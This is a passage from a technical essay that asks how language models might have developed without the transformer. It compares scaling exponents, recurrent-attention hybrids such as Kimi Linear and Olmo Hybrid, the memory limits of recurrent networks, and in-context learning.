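| 220 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.98 |
| 550 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.96 |

These exponents describe total loss, with no floor subtracted, so they are much smaller than the excess-loss exponents of Gundlach and colleagues. The ratio of two designs' exponents is still comparable if both designs have the same floor, because subtracting it multiplies both slopes by $L/(L-L_{\text{floor}})$ at any given loss $L$ and leaves their ratio unchanged.

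That ratio is between 0.94 and 0.98 for the xLSTM and the transformer, compared with 0.75 for the plain LSTM and the 2017-style transformer. Over six orders of magnitude in the transformer's compute, the xLSTM's ratio would shift the comparison toward the transformer by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4, compared with about 90 for the plain LSTM. The xLSTM starts ahead, so much of that shift would only reduce its lead. The two numbers in each xLSTM ratio also differ by only one to three units in the last decimal place.

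The xLSTM's lead comes largely from the amount of compute that attention uses. When models are the best size for their compute budget, xLSTMs and transformers with the same number of parameters reach about the same loss. With a context of 8,192 tokens, attention uses a good part of the transformer's budget, so the same compute can train a larger xLSTM. The xLSTM also did better at 2,048 tokens, where attention uses less compute. Beck and colleagues took their training settings for both designs from an earlier xLSTM, which may have favored the xLSTM, and some of the team work at NXAI, which develops it. They measured only loss, not particular abilities.

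In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) make a theoretical case for equal exponents, arguing that generic mechanisms fix the exponents and that architecture mostly changes the constant factor. They attribute the gain from extra width to the way a network packs many features into one vector, and the gain from extra depth to averaging over layers. Their argument is about transformers, but it may also explain the plain LSTM's shallow curve, since a one-layer network that grows only in width gets no gain from depth.

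However, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found that some changes to the transformer do alter its exponent. The largest effect came from making a network deeper during training. One such model, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a set of tests with about 20 times less compute, and the savings grew with scale. Whether two designs have equal exponents therefore has to be measured for each pair. For modern linear recurrences and transformers, the measured exponents are close to equal up to about $10^{23}$ FLOP.

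A world with these designs but no transformer would therefore need a roughly constant multiple of the compute that transformers use, and to reach the same loss, that multiple could be close to 1. Most of the delay would then come from the years before researchers had these designs.

### What researchers had by 2017, and what came later

Many of the parts are older than the transformer or appeared within months of it, without relying on self-attention:

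| Ingredient | Year | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel scan for linear recurrences | 1990 | Parallel computing |
| Residual connections | 2015 | Image recognition |
| Layer normalization | 2016 | Recurrent networks |
| Quasi-recurrent network (QRNN) | 2016 | Language modeling and translation |
| SRU, and a parallel scan for training on GPUs | 2017 | Recurrent networks |
| Linear attention | 2020 | Transformers |
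| Replacing old values in a matrix state (the delta rule) | 2021 | Linear attention |
| Balancing model size against data | 2022 | Transformer scaling studies |

The QRNN computes its gates from the last few tokens with a convolution, so, as in the SRU, only a linear update that takes little compute has to run in order. Martin and Cundy note that the SRU and QRNN papers both reported training about ten times faster than a standard optimized LSTM, even without a parallel scan, because the compute-heavy matrix multiplications no longer depended on the result for the previous token.

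The scan itself did little to speed up training at the lengths language models used in 2017. When Martin and Cundy tried it on a two-layer SRU, training ran at 0.84 times the speed of the ordinary loop with 256 tokens, 1.4 times with 4,096, and 9 times with 65,536. They also built a linear substitute for the LSTM and trained it to remember the first item in a sequence of about a million. The result is impressive as a test of memory but is little evidence about language. Balduzzi and Ghifary, whom they cite, had found in 2016 that linear versions of the LSTM and GRU generated text about as well as the originals.

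Fast training was available almost at once, but it was not enough to make recurrent networks competitive. As late as 2021, SRU++ did much worse without its attention layers. Something else had to improve, and the matrix-shaped state is an obvious candidate. Researchers arrived at its modern form in 2020 by removing the softmax from a transformer's attention.

Modern recurrent models also took their arrangement of layers from transformers. Mamba-3 follows the layout of Llama, Meta's family of transformers, in which layers that mix information between tokens alternate with feed-forward layers that process each token separately. xLSTM alternates layers in the same way. Mamba-3 also normalizes the vectors that serve as queries and keys, as many recent transformers do. Old recurrent cells have worked well inside a transformer's layout, which suggests that borrowing the layout mattered at least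 as much as borrowing from linear attention.

Modern recurrent models also relied on transformers for training settings and data, though this matters less. The ParaRNN team used a rule that came from transformers to choose how much data to train on. The web pages used for Mamba-3 had passed through a filter trained on the judgments of a Llama model. Better data would have helped recurrent models and transformers alike, and researchers could have filtered text with weaker models, so work on recurrent models would probably have been slower without transformers but would not have stopped.

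### Two readings of the history

On one reading, researchers could have begun developing modern recurrent models early, without the transformer. Linear attention requires attention, which dates from 2014, but not a transformer. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described networks that write outer products into a matrix memory. S4 came from control theory, and Lahoti and colleagues argue that the improvements in Mamba-3 follow naturally from the control-theory view but are not obvious from linear attention. Image networks such as MobileNets also did something similar to the transformer's separation of mixing positions from processing each position by the spring of 2017. Few of the best-funded teams worked on recurrence between 2018 and 2023, and many more would have done so without transformers.

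The other reading is that transformers gave researchers a direction. The outer-product memory had been in the literature for a quarter of a century, but language modelers had not scaled it up. The amount of compute self-attention needs for long texts gave them a reason to look for a more efficient substitute. Even S4 became known for its results on a benchmark that other researchers had built to compare efficient transformers. Transformers also provided a score to match and proof that a simple stack of layers would benefit from enormous amounts of compute. In 2018, an engineer getting slightly disappointing results from an SRU had no such assurance that scaling it up would help.

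The evidence favors the first reading for parallel training, which several groups developed independently by 2017 and had an obvious reason to pursue because LSTMs were slow. The second reading is stronger for the matrix state and the layout, which come directly from transformers. Both ideas seem within reach of a large field that already had attention, but they could have gone unused for a long time if nobody knew they would be worthwhile.

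Mamba came about six years after the QRNN and SRU, but that interval is a poor guide to how long the same progress would have taken without the transformer. Few people were working on recurrent models, which made progress slower than if the whole field had been involved, but they had working transformers to copy from and measure against, which made it faster. The most useful missing experiment would train a deep QRNN or SRU with a few billion parameters, using only methods from before the transformer. None of the teams above tried this, because they all wanted to build the best recurrent model they could.

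## Models that mix recurrent layers with a few attention layers

The recurrent models that come closest to the best current systems all keep some attention. In a typical hybrid, about three quarters of the layers that carry information between tokens are linear recurrences, and the rest are self-attention. These hybrids match or slightly beat pure transformers trained with the same compute, in tests at scales up to nearly that of GPT-3's training compute. They are the closest modern evidence for version (b) of the counterfactual, in which researchers keep attention but never build a whole network from it.

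### The layout of a hybrid

A hybrid keeps the transformer's layout but replaces most of the self-attention layers with recurrent ones. At a ratio of three to one, one attention layer follows every three recurrent layers. Each of these layers forms a block with the feed-forward layer after it, so a model with 32 blocks has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers.

A recurrent layer's running state suits tracking things that change over the course of a text, such as the current value of a variable in a program, while an attention layer can retrieve an exact name or number from far back. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes the same division between the two kinds of layer.

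As in SRU++, the recurrent layers also encode word order, so the attention layers don't need a separate position signal. If the transformer had not existed, researchers could therefore have built hybrids without inventing one.

Companies build hybrids mainly to process long texts more efficiently. According to *Olmo Hybrid*, a standard attention layer stores 512 megabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens, or 128 if its heads share keys and values, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 megabyte at any length. This memory saving applies when a model generates text and doesn't measure how well the model learns.

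### Comparisons with matched transformers

NVIDIA's *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), an early test at a realistic size, compared a transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid, each with about 8 billion parameters and trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. The hybrid had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 feed-forward layers and only 4 attention layers, so one in seven of the layers that move information between tokens used attention.

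| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 12 tasks | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions), five worked examples | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 53.4 | 51.9 | 58.7 |

The pure recurrent model already beat the transformer on average, but it was weak on tasks that require linking parts of the prompt. The four attention layers helped most on those tasks. The weakness had been much larger earlier, when the team trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba-2 then scored 29% on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while the transformer scored 46%. But when the models rated the text of each answer instead of choosing a letter, Mamba-2 did as well as the transformer. It seems to have learned the facts but struggled to match an answer to its letter.

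The hybrid also trailed the transformer on MMLU early in training and caught up only after 1.5 trillion tokens. It used the hardware almost as efficiently, reaching 29.9% of the processors' peak speed, compared with 30.7% for the transformer.

A second comparison comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which is a linear recurrence despite its name. It works like Gated DeltaNet but gives each channel of the state its own rate of forgetting. The researchers trained a transformer and two hybrids on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. All three were mixture-of-experts models with 48 billion parameters, of which each token used 3 billion.

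| Test | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| RULER (finding and combining facts in 128,000 tokens) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Average of eight long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear tied with the transformer on one mathematics test and lost to it on three of the eight long-text tests, despite the claim in the paper's summary of a sizeable margin on every task. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid was slightly better than the transformer on most short tests and slightly worse on long texts. Adding attention to a recurrent network therefore does not guarantee good results on long texts, and the type of recurrence also matters.

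*Kimi Linear* reports that, for a set of smaller models, the hybrid needed less compute than the transformer to reach the same loss. This result is more convincing because the hybrid used the same training settings that a careful search had found best for the transformer.

The Allen Institute extended the comparison to more training data by training Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 6 trillion tokens and comparing it with Olmo 3, its transformer of nearly the same size. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. After a second stage of training on selected data, the hybrid scored higher in all five groups of tests, including mathematics and code. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 43.1 and Olmo 3 scored 36.6. The models' data and batch sizes differed somewhat in that stage, so the token savings in the first stage are the cleaner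 result.

Olmo 3 is also an easier baseline to beat than Moonshot's transformer. Three quarters of its attention layers can attend to only the last 4,096 tokens, and the team replaced these layers with Gated DeltaNet, so both models had the same share of full attention. With the same method of adapting to longer texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Olmo 3 scored higher at 4,000 tokens, where its short windows were not a disadvantage.

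### The size of the advantage at equal compute

Saving 35% of the tokens amounts to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. Moonshot's small models suggest a little less. At equal compute, a hybrid with one attention layer in four had a perplexity of 5.65 on held-out text, compared with 5.77 for the transformer. If loss falls roughly as $C^{-0.05}$, the slope that Beck and colleagues measured for transformers, the transformer would need about 1.3 times the compute to catch up:

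$$\left(\frac{\ln 5.77}{\ln 5.65}\right)^{1/0.05}\approx 1.3$$

Extrapolations to larger models are less certain. *Olmo Hybrid* projects from runs with up to 1 billion parameters that the hybrid's loss at $10^{22}$ FLOP would be 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the 95% interval ranges from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. Assuming that both designs share the same exponents gives a statistically firmer result. The part of the loss due to limited data is then smaller for the hybrid, with a coefficient of 83.7 compared with 94.9 for the transformer. At the shared exponent of 0.22, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens to match the hybrid on that part of the loss.

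The team proposes that a hybrid learns more from each token because it can represent some computations that neither attention nor recurrence can represent alone. In their simplified model of learning, this changes the constant factor but not the exponent. Their tests give this explanation mixed support. Removing the feature that was supposed to make Gated DeltaNet more expressive left the hybrid's results almost unchanged. For the counterfactual, the size of the effect matters more than its cause, and a factor between 1.2 and 2 is small compared with the disadvantages estimated for plain LSTMs.

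### How much attention is enough

Moonshot and the Allen Institute both varied the share of attention layers while keeping the rest of the design fixed. Lower is better in both columns. Moonshot's models used about 650 million parameters per token, and the Allen Institute's had about 1 billion parameters.

| Share of attention layers | Moonshot, perplexity on held-out text | Allen Institute, bits per byte on test questions |
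|---|---|---|
| All | 5.77 | 0.682 |
| 1 in 2 | 5.66 | 0.674 |
| 1 in 4 | 5.65 | 0.669 |
| 1 in 8 | 5.70 | 0.675 |
| 1 in 16 | 5.82 | – |
| None | – | 0.677 |

In both studies, models did best with attention in a quarter of their layers, but any share from an eighth to a half beat the transformer. In Moonshot's test, a model with attention in one layer of sixteen did slightly worse than the transformer on held-out text, though it did better on its training text. In the Allen Institute's test, Gated DeltaNet beat the transformer by this measure without any attention, and adding the best share of attention lowered its score by only 0.008.

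Results for hybrids built on the older Mamba-2 are mixed. In the Allen Institute's runs, a Mamba-2 hybrid with one attention layer in four beat the transformer at 760 million parameters, scoring 0.732 against 0.747 (lower is better), but lost at 1 billion, 0.698 to 0.682. The loss appeared at only one size and conflicts with NVIDIA's result at 8 billion, where a Mamba-2 hybrid with less attention won on all 12 tasks. Still, it is a reason not to trust a hybrid's lead in small models alone.

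NVIDIA's team found the lowest loss when attention made up about 8% of all layers, counting feed-forward layers separately. Half the layers in the 8-billion-parameter hybrid were feed-forward, so 8% of all layers is about 16% of the layers that connect tokens. *Jamba* (2024), which combined attention with the original Mamba in models of 1.3 billion parameters, found no substantial difference between one attention layer in four and one in eight.

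A good recurrent network can therefore do well on average loss with little or no attention. Benchmarks that require a model to use details from its prompt are harder, but one attention layer in seven was enough for those in NVIDIA's study. SRU++ similarly got most of the benefit of attention by using it in only one layer in ten.

### Hybrids in use

By late 2026 several major developers had released hybrids:

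| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H (NVIDIA) | Mamba-2 | 8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | Mamba-2 | 15% |
| Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | Gated DeltaNet | 25% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Kimi Delta Attention | 24 of 93 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Kimi Delta Attention | 24 of 93, sparse |

The Nemotron shares come from *Olmo Hybrid* and may count feed-forward layers, as NVIDIA's 2024 study did. The Qwen shares come from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which predicts that the most capable hybrids will settle at a share of about a quarter. Alibaba's Qwen team has continued this work, releasing software for Gated DeltaNet layers in April 2026 and a report on the architecture of Qwen3.8-Next in August. *FlashQLA* (2026) cites both.

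The Kimi models are the strongest evidence that hybrids work at very large sizes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 104 billion. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear. K3 has an attention layer after every three recurrent layers, plus one more at the top.

When Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, it performed nearly as well as the best closed models. It scored 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, scoring 67.5 to Fable 5's 70.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 73.0.

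Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) in early December 2026, uses recurrent layers, and Raschka reports that it keeps all 69 from K3. Moonshot AI changed only the 24 attention layers, which now select up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token instead of attending to the whole text. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that teaches a finished language model to carry out tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. It did less well on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions. Wen Zhou (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site IT Home, reported that it was first among open-weight models there but thirteenth overall.

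These scores show that a mostly recurrent network can perform near the frontier, but not how much the recurrence contributes. Moonshot estimates that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much improvement from its compute as the company's previous model, K2. That figure includes the combined effect of the recurrent layers, a new kind of connection between layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training methods, all introduced together.

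### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, tried a hybrid design and gave it up. Its earlier models used a linear attention called Lightning Attention, but M2, a 230-billion-parameter model released in October 2025, uses full attention in all 62 layers.

MiniMax (2025) explained the decision by saying that it was still working on more efficient forms of attention, but that in a real industrial system they "still [have] some way to go" before they clearly beat full attention. One reason was a gap between benchmarks and actual use. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that the team had tested mixing full attention with either Lightning Attention or sliding-window attention. At larger scale, both mixtures were worse at multi-hop reasoning, the ability to connect several scattered clues in a long document.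 The team also found them hard to run well in production.

This is a serious objection to relying on average loss and standard tests, and it is consistent with the Allen Institute's runs, in which the Mamba-2 hybrid fell behind at the largest size. But it is weaker evidence against recurrence than it seems. Sliding-window attention also failed, and it is not recurrent. Lightning Attention is an earlier design that lacks the delta rule, which newer recurrent layers use to replace outdated content. tscholak (2025), whose team was building its own hybrids, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had never called efficient attention a dead end.

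Moonshot published nearly the opposite result within days. *Kimi Linear* reported that the hybrid improved faster than the transformer when both were trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Nine months later, K3 showed that the approach could work in a much larger model than M2. Some of the practical problems could also be solved. Independent research notes on *Kimi K3* report that one change to how its recurrent layers compute forgetting improved hardware utilization about tenfold.

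MiniMax could also go back to a design it knew would work. Without the transformer, a company would have had to release the weaker hybrid or keep improving it. Models would probably have been worse at reasoning over long documents until somebody found better recurrent layers.

### What these models borrow from transformers

The attention layers in these hybrids are nearly identical to transformer layers. The main counterfactual allows them, but "a few attention layers" can still mean quite a lot of attention. K3 has 24, twice as many as the first GPT had in total. NVIDIA's hybrid, which has four, and the Allen Institute's pure Gated DeltaNet, which had none, are better evidence that a language model can rely mainly on recurrent layers.

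Some hybrids depend on transformers more directly because developers build them from a trained transformer, replacing most of its attention layers and training the new layers to imitate the old ones. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) is part of this line of work, as is a method for turning Meta's Llama models into Mamba hybrids. Such a model inherits much of what the transformer learned, so its scores are of little use for estimating what researchers could have achieved without one.

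The comparisons by NVIDIA, Moonshot and the Allen Institute avoid that problem. Each team trained its hybrid from scratch to predict ordinary text and compared it with a transformer trained the same way. Scores from before instruction tuning are more reliable, because the example answers used in that stage often come from other models.

By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, these clean comparisons used about $2.5\times10^{22}$ FLOP per model for Kimi Linear, $1.8\times10^{23}$ for NVIDIA, and $2.5\times10^{23}$ for Olmo Hybrid, the last of which is close to GPT-3's total. So researchers could have reached GPT-3's level of loss without extra compute by using good recurrent layers and a little attention.

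However, all the recurrent layers in these comparisons date from 2023 or later. The closest test of older ones is still SRU++, which is a much smaller model. Attention may make up for a weak recurrent layer, as it did in SRU++, but the difference between Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet hybrids suggests that it does so only partly.

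## Abilities that might have stalled

Most comparisons so far measure average loss, and a small gap in average loss can hide a large gap in a particular ability. Without attention, language models would probably have been much worse at retrieving exact details from a long text and at learning a task from examples in the prompt. Adding a few attention layers restores most of both abilities. Some recurrent networks, however, can keep track of a changing situation in a way that a transformer cannot.

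### What a fixed-size state can hold

To repeat a text, a recurrent network has to read all of it and then reproduce it from its state. A state of $M$ bits can take at most $2^M$ different values, while a vocabulary of $D$ tokens allows $D^L$ different texts of length $L$. Once there are more texts than states, some texts leave the network in the same state, and it cannot reproduce them all. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, used this to prove a bound for random texts:

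$$P(\text{copying error})>1-\frac{2^M}{D^L}$$

A recurrent network whose state is 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each can store 32,000 bits in it. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries $\log_2 50{,}000\approx15.6$ bits, so the state can hold about 2,050 tokens. If the text is ten tokens longer than that, the chance that the network reproduces it perfectly from its state is less than 1 in $10^{46}$. The bound applies to every recurrent network, linear or not, and extra parameters don't help because they are the same for every text.

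In practice, models often stay far below the bound. The state of a Gated DeltaNet layer, at about 1 megabyte, could in principle hold half a million random tokens, and real text takes fewer bits to store because it is more predictable. Whether networks learn to use this capacity is the more practical question.

A transformer avoids the limit by storing vectors for every token, so its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies by searching. It takes the last $n$ tokens it has written, finds the same $n$ tokens in the original, and outputs the token that follows them there. The method fails only if the original contains the same run of $n$ tokens twice, which happens in a random text with probability below $L^2D^{-n}$. For 300 random letters and $n = 5$, that is less than 1%. A transformer they trained to copy seemed to use the same method,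 because its accuracy fell when they planted repeated runs of five or more tokens in the text.

They then trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. A 300-letter string contains only about 1,400 bits, which would fit into 44 32-bit numbers, so the recurrent models had enough memory to store it. The transformers still learned the task from about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. An LSTM, which had 40 million parameters because larger ones were hard to train, learned to copy shorter strings but never ones of 300 letters.

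Models trained on strings of at most 50 letters differed even more on longer ones. The accuracy of the LSTM and Mamba dropped to zero almost at once. The transformers declined more gradually, and one with a position signal designed for the task copied 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

The order of the input also matters. Jelassi and colleagues gave models a string and a short sequence to look up in it. When the sequence came after the string, recurrent models did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the sequence came first, they did perfectly, since they could check for a match and discard the rest. Users of recurrent models could therefore avoid some failures by asking the question before pasting in the document, but this is rarely possible in a long conversation.

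The weakness also appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba with 2.8 billion. Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than transformers of the same size, so anyone comparing the two designs by perplexity would have missed this difference.

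### Associative recall and the loss gap

Looking up a phone number is an example of associative recall, which means finding the item that was paired with a given cue earlier in the text. Language models need it constantly to predict ordinary writing. If an article has mentioned Tim Rice, a model that reaches "Tim" again can predict "Rice" by recalling the earlier pair.

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured how much such predictions contribute to the difference between attention and its alternatives. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same data. They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of neighboring tokens that had appeared earlier in the same text but was rare in the training data. The rarity condition excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can memorize during training.

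These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average loss gap between transformers and the leading alternatives. The models below have about 360 million parameters, and the figures are perplexities:

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV, 2023 version | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena (gated convolution) | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
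| Simpler gated convolution | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| Simpler gated convolution with three attention layers | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

RWKV was slightly better than the transformer on everything except recall, and Hyena was only slightly worse on other tokens. If loss falls as $C^{-0.05}$, about 1.8 times the compute would close Hyena's overall gap. On recall tokens alone, however, a Hyena with 1.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 3.43, while a transformer with 70 million had 2.41. Hyena did worse despite having 20 times the parameters and five times the training text, or roughly 100 times the compute, so a single compute-equivalent gain can't describe both its overall gap and its gap on recall.

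Arora and colleagues trace the problem to how a convolution combines tokens. Its weights depend on distance and are the same for every text, but the distance between two mentions of a name varies. In their tests on artificial data, two-layer convolutional models needed vectors with at least as many dimensions as the text had tokens to recall reliably. Attention models needed only 64 dimensions at every length they tested.

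Three attention layers removed the gap, and most of the benefit came from a small part of what those layers did. When the layers could attend only from tokens that had already occurred in the text, perplexity was 9.54, close to the transformer's 9.44. Attending from randomly chosen tokens instead made the model worse than it had been without attention.

Arora and colleagues did not test LSTMs, so the 82% may not hold for them. Unlike Hyena's filters, an LSTM's gates respond to the content of the text, which should help with recall, but an LSTM's memory is small. The figure applies most directly to a world where convolutions, rather than recurrent networks, had taken the transformer's place.

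Modern recurrent models learn to retrieve, but less sharply than transformers. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied how models choose a letter on MMLU, an exam with four options per question. In both transformers and recurrent models, one component condenses each option into a summary, and a later component picks out the right summary and its letter. In a transformer cut down to about 4 billion parameters, disabling either component lowered the MMLU score from 66% to about 25%, the same as guessing, while scores on tests of knowledge stayed at 39%.

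In the recurrent models, these components spread their weight too smoothly to shift abruptly from one exact position to another. Replacing one of them with attention raised the MMLU score more than adding attention anywhere else. This explains why NVIDIA's pure Mamba-2 model seemed to have learned the facts but struggled to match them to answer letters, and why four attention layers helped it so much. Pure recurrent models store about as much knowledge as transformers, so retrieval is a narrow weakness, but it affects many tasks. Bick and colleagues also found that mathematics problems and dialogue depended on the same few components.

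### Whether written reasoning makes up for the missing memory

A language model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, much as a person with a poor memory takes notes. In *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) asked whether this would let recurrent networks catch up with transformers. They proved that written steps make recurrent networks more capable, under a standard assumption from complexity theory, but do not remove the limit on retrieval.

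Reasoning written after a question arrives cannot recover information that the network's state has already lost. Suppose one person runs the network over a long text and gives its final state to a second person, who then asks for the token at position $k$. The second person can let the network reason for as long as they like, but it computes every step from that state and the question. If the network can answer correctly for every $k$, the state must have contained the whole text.

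The limit also affects problems that don't look like retrieval. One example is deciding whether a graph, a set of points joined by links, is a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins any two points. Wen and colleagues assign a bit to each point in a row, then link the point to one hub if its bit is 0 and to another if it is 1. The final link joins two neighboring points in the row. If their bits differ, the link connects the two groups and completes a tree. If their bits match, it creates a loop and leaves the groups separate. Because the final link could join any two neighbors, a recurrent network has to store the entire string of bits until it reads that link. A transformer of fixed size can solve the problem by writing out a walk around the graph and looking back at the list of links as it goes.

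Wen and colleagues tested this with small Mamba models and transformers on graphs of 16, 32 and 64 points. Neither design could solve the problem without writing out intermediate steps. Writing them out helped both, but Mamba's accuracy dropped sharply as the graphs grew. Adding one transformer layer to Mamba raised its accuracy to the transformer's level.

They found the same pattern in questions about Wikipedia text, with models of about 1.3 billion parameters. Each question needed facts from two paragraphs, and they used 350 questions that every model could answer from those paragraphs alone. When they mixed in up to six irrelevant paragraphs, the pure Mamba's accuracy fell most. A hybrid with four attention layers did much better. When the two useful paragraphs always came last, none of the models got noticeably worse, so the length of the text was not the problem.

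Either of two additions removes the limit in theory. Wen and colleagues proved that a recurrent network that writes out its steps can carry out any polynomial-time computation if it has either a search tool for looking up patterns in its own context or a single transformer layer on top of the recurrent ones. The search tool is more interesting for version (a) of the counterfactual because it needs no attention. But no existing training data shows a model how to use this kind of search, and Wen and colleagues offer it as a way to understand the limit rather than as a practical design.

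These proofs concern what a network can represent, whether or not it would learn to do so in training. They also assume that the text grows without limit while the state stays the same size. A large enough state can handle any particular length, so the proofs don't establish the length at which a useful model would start to fail. The experiments suggest that this length is short, because Mamba struggled with a phone list of 70 names, which was well within its theoretical capacity.

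### In-context learning

GPT-3 became famous in 2020 because it could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers measure this in-context learning either by how well a model does particular tasks with examples in the prompt or by how much better it predicts later tokens than earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues used the second measure and found that LSTMs leveled off.

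*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that most in-context learning in transformers comes from one mechanism, which combines attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and later A again. A head in an early layer has already copied information about each token into the position after it, so the position of B is marked as following an A. When the second A arrives, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends to the position with that mark and makes B more likely as the next token.

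Copying a repeated pair is a very simple form of learning from context, but the same heads may also match things that are only similar. In a prompt with several English words and their French translations, such a head could find earlier positions that played the same role and continue the pattern. Olsson and colleagues observed some heads that did both kinds of matching.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly just as induction heads formed. When they changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational, and the researchers rate its strength as medium.

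Later work adds some causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial prediction task. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

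If in-context learning depended entirely on induction heads, a network without attention would need a substitute for them. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found none. They trained networks on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then asked for the label of a ninth character. During training, each kind of character always had the same label, so a network could memorize the labels. The test used new characters with random labels, so only the examples in the sequence could help.

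The transformers learned to use the examples only if the training data resembled language in having items that appeared in bursts and many rare kinds of item. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs trained on the same data never did better than chance. Chan and colleagues matched them to the transformer in number of parameters, width and number of layers, and searched thoroughly for good settings. But the standard transformer in their experiments had 12 layers, and Google's translation team had found in 2016 that plain LSTM stacks worked very poorly beyond eight, so matching the depth may have handicapped the LSTMs.

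In *Is attention required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion after comparing 13 designs, including simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and the convolutions of Wu, Fan and colleagues. All 13 learned in context on easy versions of associative recall, fitting a line, and sorting points into clusters. On Chan and colleagues' task, 12 of the 13, including all three older recurrent designs, succeeded in at least one training run.

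These successes were unreliable. On average, the older recurrent networks tended to memorize labels, and Lee and colleagues attributed their best results to luck in the search over settings. The transformers, Hyena and Mamba were much more consistent on associative recall. An LSTM can therefore learn in context, even though Chan and colleagues' result might suggest otherwise. But a laboratory would have had trouble getting it to do so reliably.

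Lee and colleagues also trained language models with about 33 million parameters on simple children's stories. Most designs abruptly got better at using context, as Olsson and colleagues had seen in transformers, even though most had no attention heads. Transformers and Mamba improved most. An LSTM and a convolutional model reached similar overall loss but differed a good deal in how much they gained from context, so average loss again did not reflect a difference in ability.

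In-context learning may have more than one mechanism. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a circuit that pools information from the whole context into a summary of the task and then predicts from the summary. A recurrent network could do this too, because a summary fits into a fixed-size state. The circuit can handle some tasks that were not in the training data, but only under stricter conditions than an induction head needs. An LSTM might therefore recognize that a prompt calls for translation into French, a task from its training data, but fail to learn an invented code from the same number of examples.

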